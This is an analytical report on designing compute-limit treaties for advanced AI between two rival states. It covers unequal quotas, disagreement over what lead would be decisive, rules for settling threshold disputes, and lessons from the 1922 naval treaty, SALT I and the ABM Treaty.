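A large ratio gives the leader more time to respond but the follower less reason to comply with the agreement. In this model, an agreement lasts longest when the follower would need a long time to catch up but could still expect to do well in an open race. Those conditions are hard to combine because more compute improves the follower's chances in an open race but also helps it catch up sooner.

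If two countries had equal compute and equal AI, and merely getting ahead were decisive, a country that cheated would win at once and no amount of monitoring could deter it. Gan avoids this problem by assuming that a country has to advance a certain distance before its lead becomes decisive. If that distance is six months of full-speed progress, an agreement between equals still can't start. If it is 12 months, the agreement lasts 12.4 months, and if it is 18, the agreement lasts 22.8 months.

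Extending the same formula to 36 months gives an agreement that lasts almost four years. A low cap helps because it leaves a country that cheats further from decisive capability. This protects both countries, whereas an unequal ratio mainly protects the leader.

### Decisiveness as a length of lead

The decisive level can't be defined by capability alone, because two countries that reach it on the same day gain no advantage over each other. In Gan's example, if the follower cheats from the start of a 36-month pause and the leader never responds, the follower overtakes it. But the leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists, in month 39.6. So whether the follower's breakout was decisive depends on what it could do with its temporary lead.

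A treaty would therefore need a definition with two parts: a capability, and the length of time for which one country has it before the other. The second part puts a limit on the ratio. If a lead of Δ years is decisive and algorithms improve by a factor of g each year, the head start stays below Δ only if the ratio is less than g^Δ:

| Shortest decisive lead | Largest safe ratio at g = 3 | Largest safe ratio at g = 10 |
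|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 | 3.2 |
| 12 months | 3 | 10 |
| 24 months | 9 | 100 |

These limits assume equally good algorithms and one large training run in each country. At g = 3, a freeze at 7 to 1 is safe if a lead must last two years to be decisive, but not if one year is enough. Plan A's 1.75 to 1 ratio is safe in both cases, but its 10 to 1 reserve is safe in neither.

The right-hand column is falsely reassuring if progress is fast because AI is doing the research. The follower then reaches the same capability sooner, but the leader gets more done in the meantime. If effective compute grew a thousandfold a year, a 10 to 1 ratio would give a lead of only four months. That is too short to fill an ocean with sensors or build thousands of interceptors, but long enough for a cyberattack or a great deal of automated research. Negotiators would have to estimate how long a lead would be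 decisive for each route to military advantage, then set the ratio by the shortest such lead among the routes the cap doesn't already rule out.

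## How disagreement over the decisive level revives the worry

Two governments that estimated the decisive level separately would probably get different answers. One might conclude that the ratio between the quotas hardly matters under a proposed cap, while the other might conclude that the treaty would give its rival a decisive advantage. Both governments must sign the treaty, so the more worried government's estimate determines whether the ratio matters.

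### Two views of the same cap

In this report's hypothetical example, a draft treaty caps training at 10^25 FLOP of effective compute and gives one state seven times the other's quota. The state with the larger quota has a median estimate of 10^28 FLOP for the decisive level, while the other state's median is 10^26. Both estimates have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, so each state sees about a two-thirds chance that the true level is within a factor of ten of its median.

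If the uncertainty follows a normal distribution on a logarithmic scale, the two states see these chances that a cap is already above the decisive level:

| Cap in FLOP | Larger state's estimate | Smaller state's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10^23 | under 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 10^24 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 10^25 | 0.1% | 16% |
| 10^26 | 2.3% | 50% |

With the cap at 10^25, the larger state sees a chance of about one in 700 and the smaller state about one in six. The cap has to fall a hundredfold, to 10^23, to give the smaller state the same confidence as the larger one. On the capability scale that Ho and colleagues built, that reduction equals about three-quarters of the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

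A hundredfold cut in the cap would reassure the smaller state completely, but it might sign after a much smaller cut. Suppose the treaty is worth 5 to the smaller state because the treaty prevents an AI accident, on the earlier scale where everything in dispute is worth 100. If the cap turns out to be above the decisive level, the state loses 45. At a cap of 10^25, its expected loss is about 7, so it refuses. It would accept once the chance that the cap is above the decisive level fell below 11%, which happens at a cap of 6 × 10^24. If the treaty were worth only 1 to it, the cap would have to be about 10^24.

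How uncertain each state is matters as well as its median estimate. If both states put the median at 10^28 FLOP, but the smaller state's estimate had a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude, that state would again see a 16% chance that the cap was too high. Lowering that chance to 0.1% would require a cap of 10^19 FLOP, which one H100 at full speed could perform in about three hours. So research that narrowed the range of plausible levels could help a treaty even if it left everyone's best guess unchanged.

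The disagreement also grows over time if the cap is fixed in physical FLOP. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the smaller state's estimate rises from 16% to 30% after one year and 48% after two. The larger state's estimate rises from 0.1% to only 2% by then, so it would still feel safe when its rival thought the odds were about even.

### Who pays for reassurance

In this example, the less worried state would also lose more under a lower cap. If the quotas fell a hundredfold along with the training cap, then of the earlier pair of states, the one with 700 AI workers would lose 87% of its total labour and the one with 100 would lose about half. The larger state would give up most of its AI economy to prevent a danger it considers negligible, so it has good reason to ask whether its rival really believes in the danger.

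A sincere fear also weakens the smaller state's bargaining position. If it thinks the decisive level is around 10^26, it should expect an unrestrained rival to pass that level soon, so a treaty with a cap of 10^25 may be much safer than no treaty. It can credibly threaten to walk away only if it expects to catch up in a race or thinks the larger state fears a race even more.

The estimates could also be the other way round. If the larger state put the decisive level at 10^26 and the smaller one put it at 10^28, the smaller state would ask for little in return for accepting a 7 to 1 ratio. But the larger state would believe that its bigger quota might be decisive, and would fight hard to keep it. The smaller state would then have to wonder whether its rival knew something it didn't.

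### Honest disagreement and bargaining tactics

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why states fight when a negotiated settlement could spare both sides the losses of war. One of his two main answers is that leaders have private information about their strength or resolve and reasons to misrepresent it. The other is that states can't bind themselves to keep a bargain, which is the problem of breakout.

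His example has two states dividing $100, with war costing each $20. If each is certain it would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division can give both that much. With these numbers, no peaceful bargain is possible once their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 140%. Smaller disagreements leave room for a deal because war is expensive. Similarly, two governments can disagree about the decisive level and still sign a compute treaty if it is valuable enough to both.

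Fearon gives three reasons why leaders might disagree about who would win. Emotion or nationalism could bias them, analysts could reach different conclusions because the world is complicated, or one side could know something the other doesn't. He counts only the last as fully rational, following the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. But Fearon also finds complexity an entirely plausible explanation. Complexity alone may be enough to cause disagreement over the decisive level, since published thresholds for AI agreements differ by a factor of ten thousand even though the people proposing them had no military secrets to protect.

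Governments do have such secrets. An American laboratory might have found that a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP can pick mobile launchers out of satellite images. If Washington cited this as a reason for a low cap, China would start hiding its launchers differently. China's secret could instead be a weakness, such as its engineers' belief that a fairly modest model could break into its nuclear command network. Beijing would then have a strong reason to demand a low cap, and an even stronger reason not to explain the demand. Fearon notes that states may conceal their capabilities when revealing them would make them vulnerable or spoil a first strike.

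Concealment can also make the other side too relaxed. Before the war of 1904, many Russians had a low opinion of Japan's military. Fearon cites the historian Ian Nish's suggestion that this opinion may have come from the Japanese army's deliberate secrecy. The British, who had recently become Japan's allies, were better informed. A government that hides what its AI can do may similarly lead its rival to accept a cap that is too high.

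Talking doesn't resolve the disagreement. In one of Fearon's models, a state decides how much territory to seize, and its rival can first announce what it would fight for. If a tough announcement led the first state to seize less, the rival would make that announcement whether or not it was true, so the first state learns nothing from it. The same problem affects estimates of the decisive level. If low estimates lead to lower caps, the smaller state has a reason to announce a low estimate whatever it believes, and the larger state has a reason to announce a high one.

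On 18 July 1914, Germany's foreign secretary, Gottlieb von Jagow, wrote that there was "certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg" over Austria's plans for Serbia. Three days later, the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia couldn't tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. Russia meant the warning, but German leaders discounted it because they knew Russia had reason to exaggerate.

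A claim is more informative if making it requires a sacrifice that a bluffer would not find worthwhile. Suppose the larger state thinks there is a 20% chance that the smaller state has real evidence of a low decisive level. If every bluffer would make the same claim, hearing it leaves the estimate at 20%. If the claim requires a sacrifice that only a quarter of bluffers would make, the estimate rises to 50%. The smaller state might cut its own quota or let inspectors into its military laboratories. But such signals can be dangerous. Fearon's examples include mobilising troops, and a state that wanted to prove it feared for its nuclear forces might put them on higher alert.

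Commitment problems may be a greater danger than private information, however. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so explaining why a particular dispute led to war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to AI and considers commitment problems the more serious. If that is right, two states could agree on exactly where the decisive level was and still fail to reach a treaty because neither trusted the other to stay below it.

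### The missing procedure in Plan A

Plan A shows how such a dispute might look after a treaty is in force. In the scenario, a Chinese company gets promising results in 2031 in continual learning, which would let an AI learn on the job from fairly small amounts of data. Because the plan makes AI research transparent, companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice.

The technique would be worth a lot of money. But the plan's safety checks rely on studying a model before anyone deploys it, and they could become worthless if the model picks up new abilities afterwards. Any secret AI project could also use the discovery. Chinese regulators think the work is fine, while American regulators and outside risk assessors want to ban it. The American president calls Xi Jinping, and they bargain, threaten and yell at each other. Xi finally agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.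 In general, the AI Futures Project expects a practice to be banned everywhere if most nations, weighted by bargaining power, consider it unsafe.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique published in July 2026, objects that Plan A is only half of a deal because it explains in detail how governments would see and could destroy each other's compute, but has no procedure for deciding what the compute may be used for. It argues that an agreement should narrow the range of outcomes that raw power can produce, as the World Trade Organization's dispute settlement system is supposed to do. Governments would hesitate to make their economies so vulnerable without knowing what would happen between a disagreement and the destruction of their data centres.

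The critic also doubts that a good procedure only needs to be drafted. A rule acceptable to the United States would tend to be unacceptable to China, and vice versa. Two parties that disagree cannot settle the matter by majority vote, and neither would want to give other countries the deciding vote.

Nuclear deterrence is easier because a missile launch is a clear event. Radar stations in Siberia, Greenland and Canada can detect one, and each side knows that the other can. The critic asks how well deterrence would work if the only sign of a launch were that a panel of experts who often disagreed had agreed that one had probably happened. Danger from AI is closer to that situation. A government might therefore doubt that its rival would destroy everyone's compute in response to dangerous AI, and worry that it would do so for some other reason. For example, China might do it because its economy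 depended less on AI chips than America's did.

One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and thought it had made the best choice. The author invited suggestions for a better system and said the team might work on one later. The author thought transparency and the mutual threat to compute would be a significant improvement on the present, even if governments had to improvise in each case. The critic answered that the lack of structure would make governments reluctant to sign.

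Two governments that can see a dangerous technique early seem better off than two that discover it afterwards. But if influence decides what the treaty bans, unequal quotas matter in two ways. A state with more compute gets more from its AI, and the extra wealth and influence also help it set the next threshold. A cap that begins well below the decisive level could then gradually rise to suit that state.

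The continual-learning dispute was also about a technique, not a breach of a compute limit. Even if the two governments had agreed on a FLOP limit at the start, they would have had to estimate the danger again.

Friedman makes the related criticism that a shared danger doesn't settle who sets the capability thresholds. Plan A offers China access to algorithms and time to catch up, the terms Washington is most likely to reject. A deal that preserved a decisive American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Friedman also objects to attributing Chinese reluctance to a lack of information. China's leaders could fully understand the risks and still prefer weaker AI that they control.

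If so, better evidence about the decisive level would help less than the belief example implies. Inspectors can check whether a training run exceeded the cap, but the parties would still have to trust the people who classify techniques, weigh evidence and settle disputes. Friedman would start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and third-party dispute resolution, and treat anything like Plan A as a distant possibility.

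### Rules for settling threshold disputes

A treaty needs a rule for choosing a cap when the parties' estimates differ. The table applies four such rules to the belief example, assuming that everyone accepts a 0.1% chance of error and that both states report their estimates honestly.

| Rule | Resulting cap in FLOP | Who gains | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lower estimate prevails | 10^23 | The more worried state | It rewards exaggeration |
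| Mutual veto | Whatever the treaty started with | The state that prefers the starting cap | The cap can't respond to new evidence |
| Expert panel, weighing both views equally | 1.7 × 10^23 | Mostly the more worried state | Governments reject its findings |
| Fixed-term review | Unchanged until the review | The state better placed for a race afterwards | The deadline starts a race |

Setting the cap by the lower estimate makes sense if a cap that is too high does much more harm than one that is too low. Scher and colleagues chose a conservative limit for their draft agreement for that reason. But a state with few chips loses little by exaggerating the danger, because each cut falls mostly on its rival.

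A treaty could discourage exaggeration by limiting how often a state may demand a reduction, or by making each reduction temporary. For instance, it might let either state lower the cap threefold for six months, once every two years. Both states would then save the right for when they were seriously worried. But a threefold cut would be too small if the original cap was a hundred times too high.

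Under a mutual veto, the cap changes only when both governments agree. Aarne and Petrie analyse a version in which AI chips enforce the limits themselves and accept new rules only if every government whose approval is required has signed them. This protects each government from rules designed to hurt it. But the most risk-tolerant government decides how much risk everyone takes, because no new restriction can pass without its signature.

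The outcome then depends on where the cap starts. The larger state can block any reduction from 10^25, and the smaller state can block any increase from 10^23, so the same voting rule can produce caps a hundred times apart. Better algorithms also allow more capability under a fixed cap, so the less worried state gains just by refusing to vote.

Temporary rules would prevent that. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each set of rules might last about three months, after which the chips would lock if the governments hadn't agreed on a new one. But a state that had secretly freed its own chips could shut down its rival's by refusing to sign. Their remedy is to let some fraction of the approving governments extend the old rules. This works badly with only two governments. If one signature is enough, the state that prefers the old rules can extend them alone. If both must sign, either state can again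 threaten the other by refusing.

A better fallback might be a restrictive set of basic rules that still allows small computations. The worried state wouldn't have to accept an outdated cap, and no country's hospitals would lose the AI systems they use. Aarne and Petrie think such a fallback would be very hard to build into early versions of the chips.

Adding other countries doesn't solve the problem either. A coalition could outvote a major power and, for example, slow down a type of chip used mostly by that country. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect the major powers to insist on their own vetoes, which leaves the treaty with roughly the same problem as before.

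An expert panel could combine the two states' estimates. Averaging the medians, 10^28 and 10^26, on a log scale gives 10^27, and a cap of 10^24 at the 0.1% standard. But this average ignores the possibility that the smaller state is right. If the panel thinks each state's forecast is equally likely to be correct, it needs a cap of about 1.7 × 10^23. Even if it gives the smaller state's forecast only a 10% chance, the cap is about 6 × 10^23, or 16 times lower than 10^25, the cap based on the larger state's forecast alone. A government that thinks there is even a small chance its rival is right should therefore accept a much lower cap than its own best guess implies.

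Finke considers asking a council of experts for an overall estimate of the risk, such as the chance of human extinction over 25 years. Governments might reject the answer because they are more or less cautious than the experts, or because they care about different dangers, with one worried mainly about unemployment and the other about AI escaping human control. Finke expects that ceding control to the experts would make governments less willing to sign an agreement at all. Finke also thinks a survey of American and Chinese AI experts would currently produce many contradictory answers and no clear majority.

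The council could instead answer narrower questions, such as whether testers can still make a model produce harmful output after a fixed number of hours. Those would be easier to settle but concern safety more than military advantage. A panel also can't weigh military uses that neither government will reveal, and its members might split by nationality. Joint testing would give it better evidence about general abilities, though not about how a navy would use them.

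Finke recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits. If the parties couldn't accept them, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A state could also leave after four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke chose this notice period partly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, which gives an idea of how quickly a country outside the treaty could become a threat.

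The main attraction of periodic review is that neither side has to accept the other's estimate permanently. But five years is too long to keep a limit in physical FLOP fixed. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a cap of 10^25 FLOP would allow as much capability after five years as 2.4 × 10^27 FLOP would today. In the belief example, the smaller state would then see a 92% chance that the cap was too high, and even the larger state would see a 27% chance. The cap would have to fall on a schedule between reviews, as a separate part of the agreement.

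Finke also warns that developers who expect the agreement to end could spend its last years preparing to expand. Companies would know when to lobby. The larger state would enter the review with the better alternative to a deal, and four months' notice would do little to offset its head start if the talks failed.

Of these rules, a low starting cap that falls automatically on a schedule, with a veto on increases, seems the most robust. The worried state doesn't have to prove anything to keep its protection, and neither government can weaken the limit by doing nothing. But this rule gives the larger state the least of what it wants, so that state might demand something in return, such as freedom to build more chips for closely supervised civilian use.

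### When equal quotas are simpler

The two states could avoid much of this by equalising the quotas. Aarne and Petrie distinguish sovereignty guarantees from balance-of-power guarantees. In a sovereignty guarantee, a state promises that its AI won't threaten others' security, for instance by undermining their nuclear deterrents. A balance-of-power guarantee keeps any state from getting too far ahead. Aarne and Petrie expect leading states to prefer sovereignty guarantees, which let them keep most of AI's benefits, and lagging states to prefer balance-of-power guarantees.

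An unequal treaty with a low cap is mainly a sovereignty guarantee, and it works only if the smaller state believes the estimate of the decisive level. Equal quotas require less agreement about that level. The smaller state also has reason to demand equal quotas early, because if an unforeseen technology later threatens its deterrent, it may already be too far behind to bargain effectively.

Equal quotas can even leave the larger state with more compute than a low cap would. The quotas start at 7 and 1, measured in units of the smaller state's quota. Cutting both a hundredfold leaves 0.07 and 0.01. Reducing only the larger quota leaves 1 and 1, so the larger state keeps about 14 times as much as under the hundredfold cut. If cutting both by a factor of 1.7 is enough to get the smaller state to sign, the larger state keeps about 4 units and should prefer the lower cap. In general, equal quotas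 leave the larger state with more compute whenever the cut needed to satisfy its rival is bigger than the initial ratio between their quotas.

This comparison counts only how much compute the larger state keeps, not its lead. But a government that says the ratio doesn't matter below the cap should place little military value on that lead. Whether it accepts equality is therefore a useful test of what it believes, and accepting would be a costly signal of the kind Fearon describes. A refusal would be weaker evidence, because the government might want the extra compute for economic reasons or fear that Congress would never approve equality with China.

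The decisive level still matters under equal quotas, because both states need a cap to prevent the accident that led them to negotiate. If they are wrong about the level, both could be close to a decisive capability at once, and a secret algorithmic discovery might put one of them ahead. In Gan's model, equality also makes it easier for a cheating follower to catch up. The two sides would still have to agree whether to count chips or operations.

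Equal quotas are easiest to justify when the two sides' estimates of the decisive level are far apart and neither side can explain its estimate without revealing secrets. When the estimates are close, a modest reduction in the cap is likely to be a smaller sacrifice than equalizing quotas.

The treaty could also combine the two approaches by tying the ratio to the cap. In the belief example, it could allow a ratio of 7 to 1 at a cap of 10^23, about 2.6 to 1 at 10^24, and equal quotas at 10^25. The larger state would keep its lead where both governments considered it harmless and give it up where its rival thought it might be decisive, so it would have to choose between a higher cap and a larger share. Washington would lose its lead just as the permitted AI became more useful, although Plan A also narrows the ratio as compute grows.

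## What earlier arms treaties show

Governments have signed treaties with unequal military limits before, and they argued over how large a rival's advantage must be to be dangerous, which is much the same question that a compute treaty raises. In 1922 the United States and Japan largely agreed on the answer, and that made their treaty harder to negotiate. In 1972 Americans disagreed about whether a lead in nuclear missiles could ever be large enough to be dangerous. A limit on missile defences from the same year is the closest precedent for a low cap on compute. It lasted 30 years, even though for nearly all of that time only one side had a working defence.

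### Battleships in 1922

The Washington Naval Treaty halted a race in capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers). It limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons each and Japan to 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. *Five Arms Control Lessons* (Costlow, 2022) rounds these figures to 500,000 and 300,000.

Japan's naval planners had wanted at least 70% of American strength, while American planners insisted on no more than 60%, according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. Both navies thought even this ten-point gap could decide a war in the Pacific. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, the American delegation insisted on its figure because the US Navy's assessment basically matched Japan's.

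An encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, gives part of the Japanese reasoning. The planners expected to fight the American fleet in two halves, and they calculated that an advantage of 7 to 5 in the first battle would leave them enough ships to win the second. Lanchester's square law, under which strength grows with the square of numbers, shows why 60% and 70% could look so different. Suppose the United States has ten ships and sends five at a time:

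| Japanese share of American strength | Japanese ships in the first battle | Japanese ships left afterwards | American ships in the second battle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 6 | 3.3 | 5 |
| 70% | 7 | 4.9 | 5 |
| 80% | 8 | 6.2 | 5 |

In this simple model, the second battle is even if Japan's fleet is 70.7% as large as the American fleet. A separate Japanese rule of thumb, that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be 1.5 times as strong as the defender, gave a similar answer. With Japan at 60%, the American fleet would be 1.67 times as strong, and with Japan at 70% only 1.43 times. But both calculations depend on how the war is fought. If the United States kept its ten ships together, they would beat either six or seven Japanese ships.

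The two navies agreed on the decisive level, but this did not help the negotiators because the two proposed ratios lay on either side of it. Every ship between 60% and 70% seemed to matter a great deal. A shared estimate of the decisive level makes the ratio less important only if both sides' forces are far from that level.

The negotiators solved this by limiting what the larger American fleet could do near Japan. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the senior Japanese delegate, asked for a limit on Pacific fortifications to make up for Japan's smaller fleet. Article XIX of the treaty (National Library of New Zealand copy) kept bases and fortifications on specified American, British and Japanese territories as they were. The United States could still fortify Hawaii, but not Guam or the Philippines, so its fleet would have no strong base nearby if it fought near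 Japan.

If the lack of a base reduced the American fleet's strength by a seventh, ten American ships would fight like roughly 8.6. Japan's six would be 70% of that, which is the ratio Japan wanted, without building another ship. The equivalent in a compute treaty would be a limit on interceptors or undersea sensors.

Two Japanese admirals drew opposite conclusions from the size of American industry. Katō Kanji, the delegation's chief naval aide, thought war with the United States was inevitable and that Japan had to prepare as thoroughly as possible because the Americans could build far more ships. Katō Tomosaburō saw the same fact as a reason to sign, because a treaty would also make the Americans reduce their fleet, as the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22* explains. Tomosaburō compared the treaty with an open race that Japan would lose, while his opponents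 compared it with the fleet Japan would need to win a war. A Chinese government would have to choose between the same two comparisons.

American codebreakers were also reading Japan's cables, so the American delegation knew that Tokyo would accept 60% if it had to. That made it much easier to refuse 70%. The ratio was only part of a wider settlement. In *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, reproduced by Teaching American History, an American naval writer described the aim as to improve policies in the Far East first, making war less likely and a limit on armaments possible.

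The Washington treaty did not limit the number of smaller warships, which could weigh up to 10,000 tons and carry 8-inch guns, so countries competed in building cruisers instead. A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too. It gave Japan about 60% of American strength in heavy cruisers and 70% in light cruisers and destroyers. Many Japanese officers resented any inferior ratio, and their influence grew. In December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty, which ended two years later.

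The 70% figure still mattered after the treaty ended. In 1941 Japanese planners estimated that their navy had reached about 70% of American strength, and that American shipbuilding would reduce this to 50% by 1943 and 30% by 1944. The American oil embargo was a more urgent reason for Japan to go to war, but the navy also concluded from these estimates that its chances would only get worse. A widely believed threshold can therefore encourage preventive war.

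### Missiles in 1972

The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union produced two agreements in May 1972, known as SALT I. One of them, the Interim Agreement, froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. The text published by the Federation of American Scientists, *Interim Agreement* (1972), allowed the Soviet Union 950 launchers on 62 modern submarines and the United States 710 on 44. It set no totals for land-based missiles but banned new launchers for them. The Soviet Union had 1,618 land-based launchers and the United States had 1,054. Including submarine launchers, the Soviet Union had 2,358 in place or under construction and the United States had 1,710, a ratio of about 1.4 to 1.

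American officials could accept this because they judged missiles by whether enough would survive an attack to retaliate. The Pentagon had tried to work out how many were enough. *How Much Is Enough?* (1971), by former Pentagon analysts Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, gives estimates that 400 one-megaton warheads reaching their targets would kill 30% of the Soviet population and destroy 76% of Soviet industry. Doubling the number to 800 would raise those figures only to 39% and 77%, so warheads beyond the first few hundred added little to the threat.

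Unequal limits mattered less under SALT I because each side had more than enough missiles to retaliate, whereas under a low compute cap they would matter less because neither side had enough compute to win. Mistakes in setting the limits were easier to correct under SALT I. A government that feared too few of its missiles would survive an attack could make them harder to find or replace them with better ones, which the Interim Agreement allowed. Under a compute cap, a government that fears its rival has too much would have to persuade the rival to accept less.

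The launcher totals also left out several American advantages. The United States had more warheads, about three times as many heavy bombers, and allies with missile submarines. The Soviet delegation declared that NATO could have up to 50 submarines and 800 launchers, and that the agreed difference only partly compensated for America's submarine bases abroad. The American delegation rejected this. Each government could therefore call the agreement unfair to itself, depending on whose forces it counted. Negotiators of a compute cap would have the same argument about American-owned data centres in the Gulf.

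Senator Henry Jackson, who led the domestic opposition, complained that the agreement fixed the United States at a 4 to 1 disadvantage in total missile payload, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. An analysis in an archive collection from the National Institute for Public Policy (2022) identifies an important disagreement over the baseline. Supporters compared the limits with the forces the Soviet Union would probably have built in five years without an agreement, not with the forces that existed when the talks began.

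Jackson proposed an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not set lower limits for the United States than for the Soviet Union. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* records that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, attacked the proposal and asked how Americans would feel if Moscow attached reservations to an agreement its leader had signed. Henry Kissinger, then the national security adviser, replied that the White House was neutral. Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* shows that the Senate adopted the amendment 56 to 35 on 14 September.

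Congress thus approved an unequal agreement while asking the president not to negotiate another one. Many experts thought the difference in launchers was harmless, and the United States had advantages elsewhere, but Congress still would not accept having fewer launchers permanently. This is some of the best evidence that a low cap might not persuade Beijing to accept a smaller quota, even if Chinese scientists agreed that the ratio didn't matter militarily.

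In July 1974 Kissinger, by then secretary of state, asked reporters in Moscow, "What in the name of God is strategic superiority?" He also asked what anyone could do with it when weapons existed in such numbers. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Henry Kissinger's Mixed Record on Nuclear Arms Control*, he was answering critics who feared that the Soviet advantage in payload would become an advantage in fighting a nuclear war. They included Jackson and Paul Nitze, who had just left the American negotiating team in protest.

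In *Foreign Affairs* in 1976, Nitze focused on what each side would have left after a first strike. In an illustration with invented numbers, one side has 1,400 land-based missiles, 250 of which carry eight accurate warheads each, and the other has 1,000 missiles in silos. The first side fires all 250 of those missiles, aiming two warheads at each silo, and destroys 90% of the silos. It has 1,150 missiles left and its victim has 100, so the ratio has risen from 1.4:1 to 11.5:1. The victim's submarines could still destroy the attacker's cities, but the attacker could then destroy the victim's. Nitze feared that an American president in the victim's position might give in, and that the Soviet Union could benefit from fear of this outcome without firing anything.

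Kissinger's question is a good one if the victim's leaders would retaliate anyway, but Nitze's argument is better if they would back down, and no experiment could show which they would do. Kissinger didn't hold consistently to one side. He later blamed the Moscow remark on fatigue and exasperation, and in a memoir extract in Time's *The Detente Dilemma* he wrote that American strategy since 1945 had relied on nuclear superiority to offset Soviet advantages in conventional forces and geography. On that account, superiority had been useful without a war, much as an AI advantage below the bargaining threshold might be.

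The dispute continued over the next treaty, SALT II. The Heritage Foundation's *SALT II* describes one camp that thought marginal differences between forces were unimportant and another that thought even seemingly marginal ones mattered. By then the negotiators had largely avoided the question by agreeing to equal numbers. In November 1974, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*, they settled on 2,400 missiles and bombers for each side, of which 1,320 could carry multiple independently aimed warheads. The two countries signed the treaty in 1979, but the US Senate never ratified it.

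The unequal freeze was meant to be temporary. The treaty narrative reproduced by the Aerospace Corporation (2021) calls it a "holding action", and the agreement had a five-year term. Governments may accept an unequal ratio more easily for a few years than permanently. But when a compute agreement expires, the country with the larger quota has a head start, and a short term makes that happen sooner.

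### Missile defences as a low cap

The other agreement of 1972, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, limited defences against long-range missiles. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems (ABM Treaty)* gives the original limits as two sites per country, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. A defence would have been decisive if it could stop most of a retaliatory strike, but 100 interceptors could stop fewer than 6% of the 1,710 American missiles, even if every one hit its target.

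At this level, the ratio mattered little. The United States closed its only site in 1976, within months of completing it, while the Soviet Union kept interceptors around Moscow. For the next quarter of a century the ratio was dozens of interceptors to none, and the United States made little effort to match the Soviet system. Having no defence put it at almost no disadvantage, because the treaty also kept the Soviet one small. This case supports the low-cap argument better than any other here.

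The same limit gave less protection to countries with fewer missiles. Kissinger's office expected critics to say that the Moscow defence would help the Soviet Union against China, Britain and France (*Special SALT Briefing Notes*, 1972). Britain often had only one submarine with 16 missiles on patrol, so 100 interceptors were a serious obstacle, and it spent about £1 billion on a warhead system called Chevaline to get past them. A compute cap that keeps the United States and China from threatening each other could similarly leave either of them with a decisive advantage over a smaller state.

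### The line drawn in 1997

The ABM Treaty did not limit theatre missile defences, which protect against shorter-range missiles, but it banned giving them the ability to stop strategic missiles, a term it never defined. This gap became more important after Iraq fired Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia in 1991, which increased American interest in the better theatre defences the United States was already developing. The Congressional Research Service's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Demarcation and Succession Agreements* describes how American and Russian negotiators spent almost four years trying to draw a line between theatre and strategic defences.

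The available definitions were far apart. SALT I had counted a Soviet submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 km, so a strict reading would have made almost any defence against longer-range missiles an ABM system. But China had a theatre missile with a range of 3,500 km, and the United States wanted to be able to stop it. Range and speed are closely related, because a missile has to travel faster to go farther. A rough calculation, which ignores air resistance and assumes the most efficient path, gives these speeds:

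| Range in km | Speed needed in km per second | Relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 3.5 | Shortest-range submarine missile covered by SALT I |
| 3,500 | 5.2 | China's theatre missile |
| 5,500 | 6.1 | SALT I's minimum range for a land-based strategic missile |
| 10,000 | 7.2 | A typical intercontinental missile |

The United States proposed that a defence should count as an ABM system only if it had demonstrated that it could destroy a target moving faster than 5 km per second. Russia wanted to set the line at 3 km per second, the speed of a missile with a range of about 1,000 km, and to limit interceptors to the same speed. It objected to the word "demonstrated" because it thought a system could work against strategic missiles even if nobody had tested it against one. It also wanted limits on how many theatre defences each side deployed and where.

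Both sides proposed speed limits that suited their interests. A limit of 3 km per second would have allowed the Army's most advanced interceptor, which flew at about 2.8 km per second, but banned two Navy designs with speeds of 4 to 4.8 km per second. The United States offered compromises, including a limited number of tests of faster interceptors each year, then withdrew some after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994 and objected to the negotiations.

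The final agreements were signed in September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) made a defence automatically legal if its interceptors never exceeded 3 km per second in tests, its targets never exceeded 5 km per second, and the targets' range never exceeded 3,500 km. The second agreement applied the same target limits to faster interceptors and banned interceptors in space, but let each government decide whether its faster systems complied with the treaty. An interceptor speed of 3 km per second had therefore become the dividing line between two sets of rules, although some American critics mistook it for a limit.

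The target speed matched the Chinese missile, and the interceptor speed was just above that of a weapon the United States had nearly developed. Neither speed came from an estimate of how many Russian missiles the defences could stop. Similarly, the MIRI draft's training limit of 10^24 FLOP is just below the compute used for an existing Chinese model. Such limits are easier to agree on because everyone can see what they permit, but they may have little to do with the level at which the danger begins.

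Critics attacked the agreements from both directions. Some arms-control specialists argued that an interceptor able to hit a target moving at 5 km per second would still have considerable ability against one moving at 7 km per second, because its performance would decline gradually. For an interceptor flying at 3 km per second, the highest possible closing speed would rise by a quarter, from 8 to 10 km per second. They also objected to a promise that theatre defences would pose no "realistic threat" to the other side's forces, because it allowed defences that could stop some strategic missiles but were too small to undermine deterrence. The original treaty prohibited giving even one theatre interceptor the ability to stop one strategic missile.

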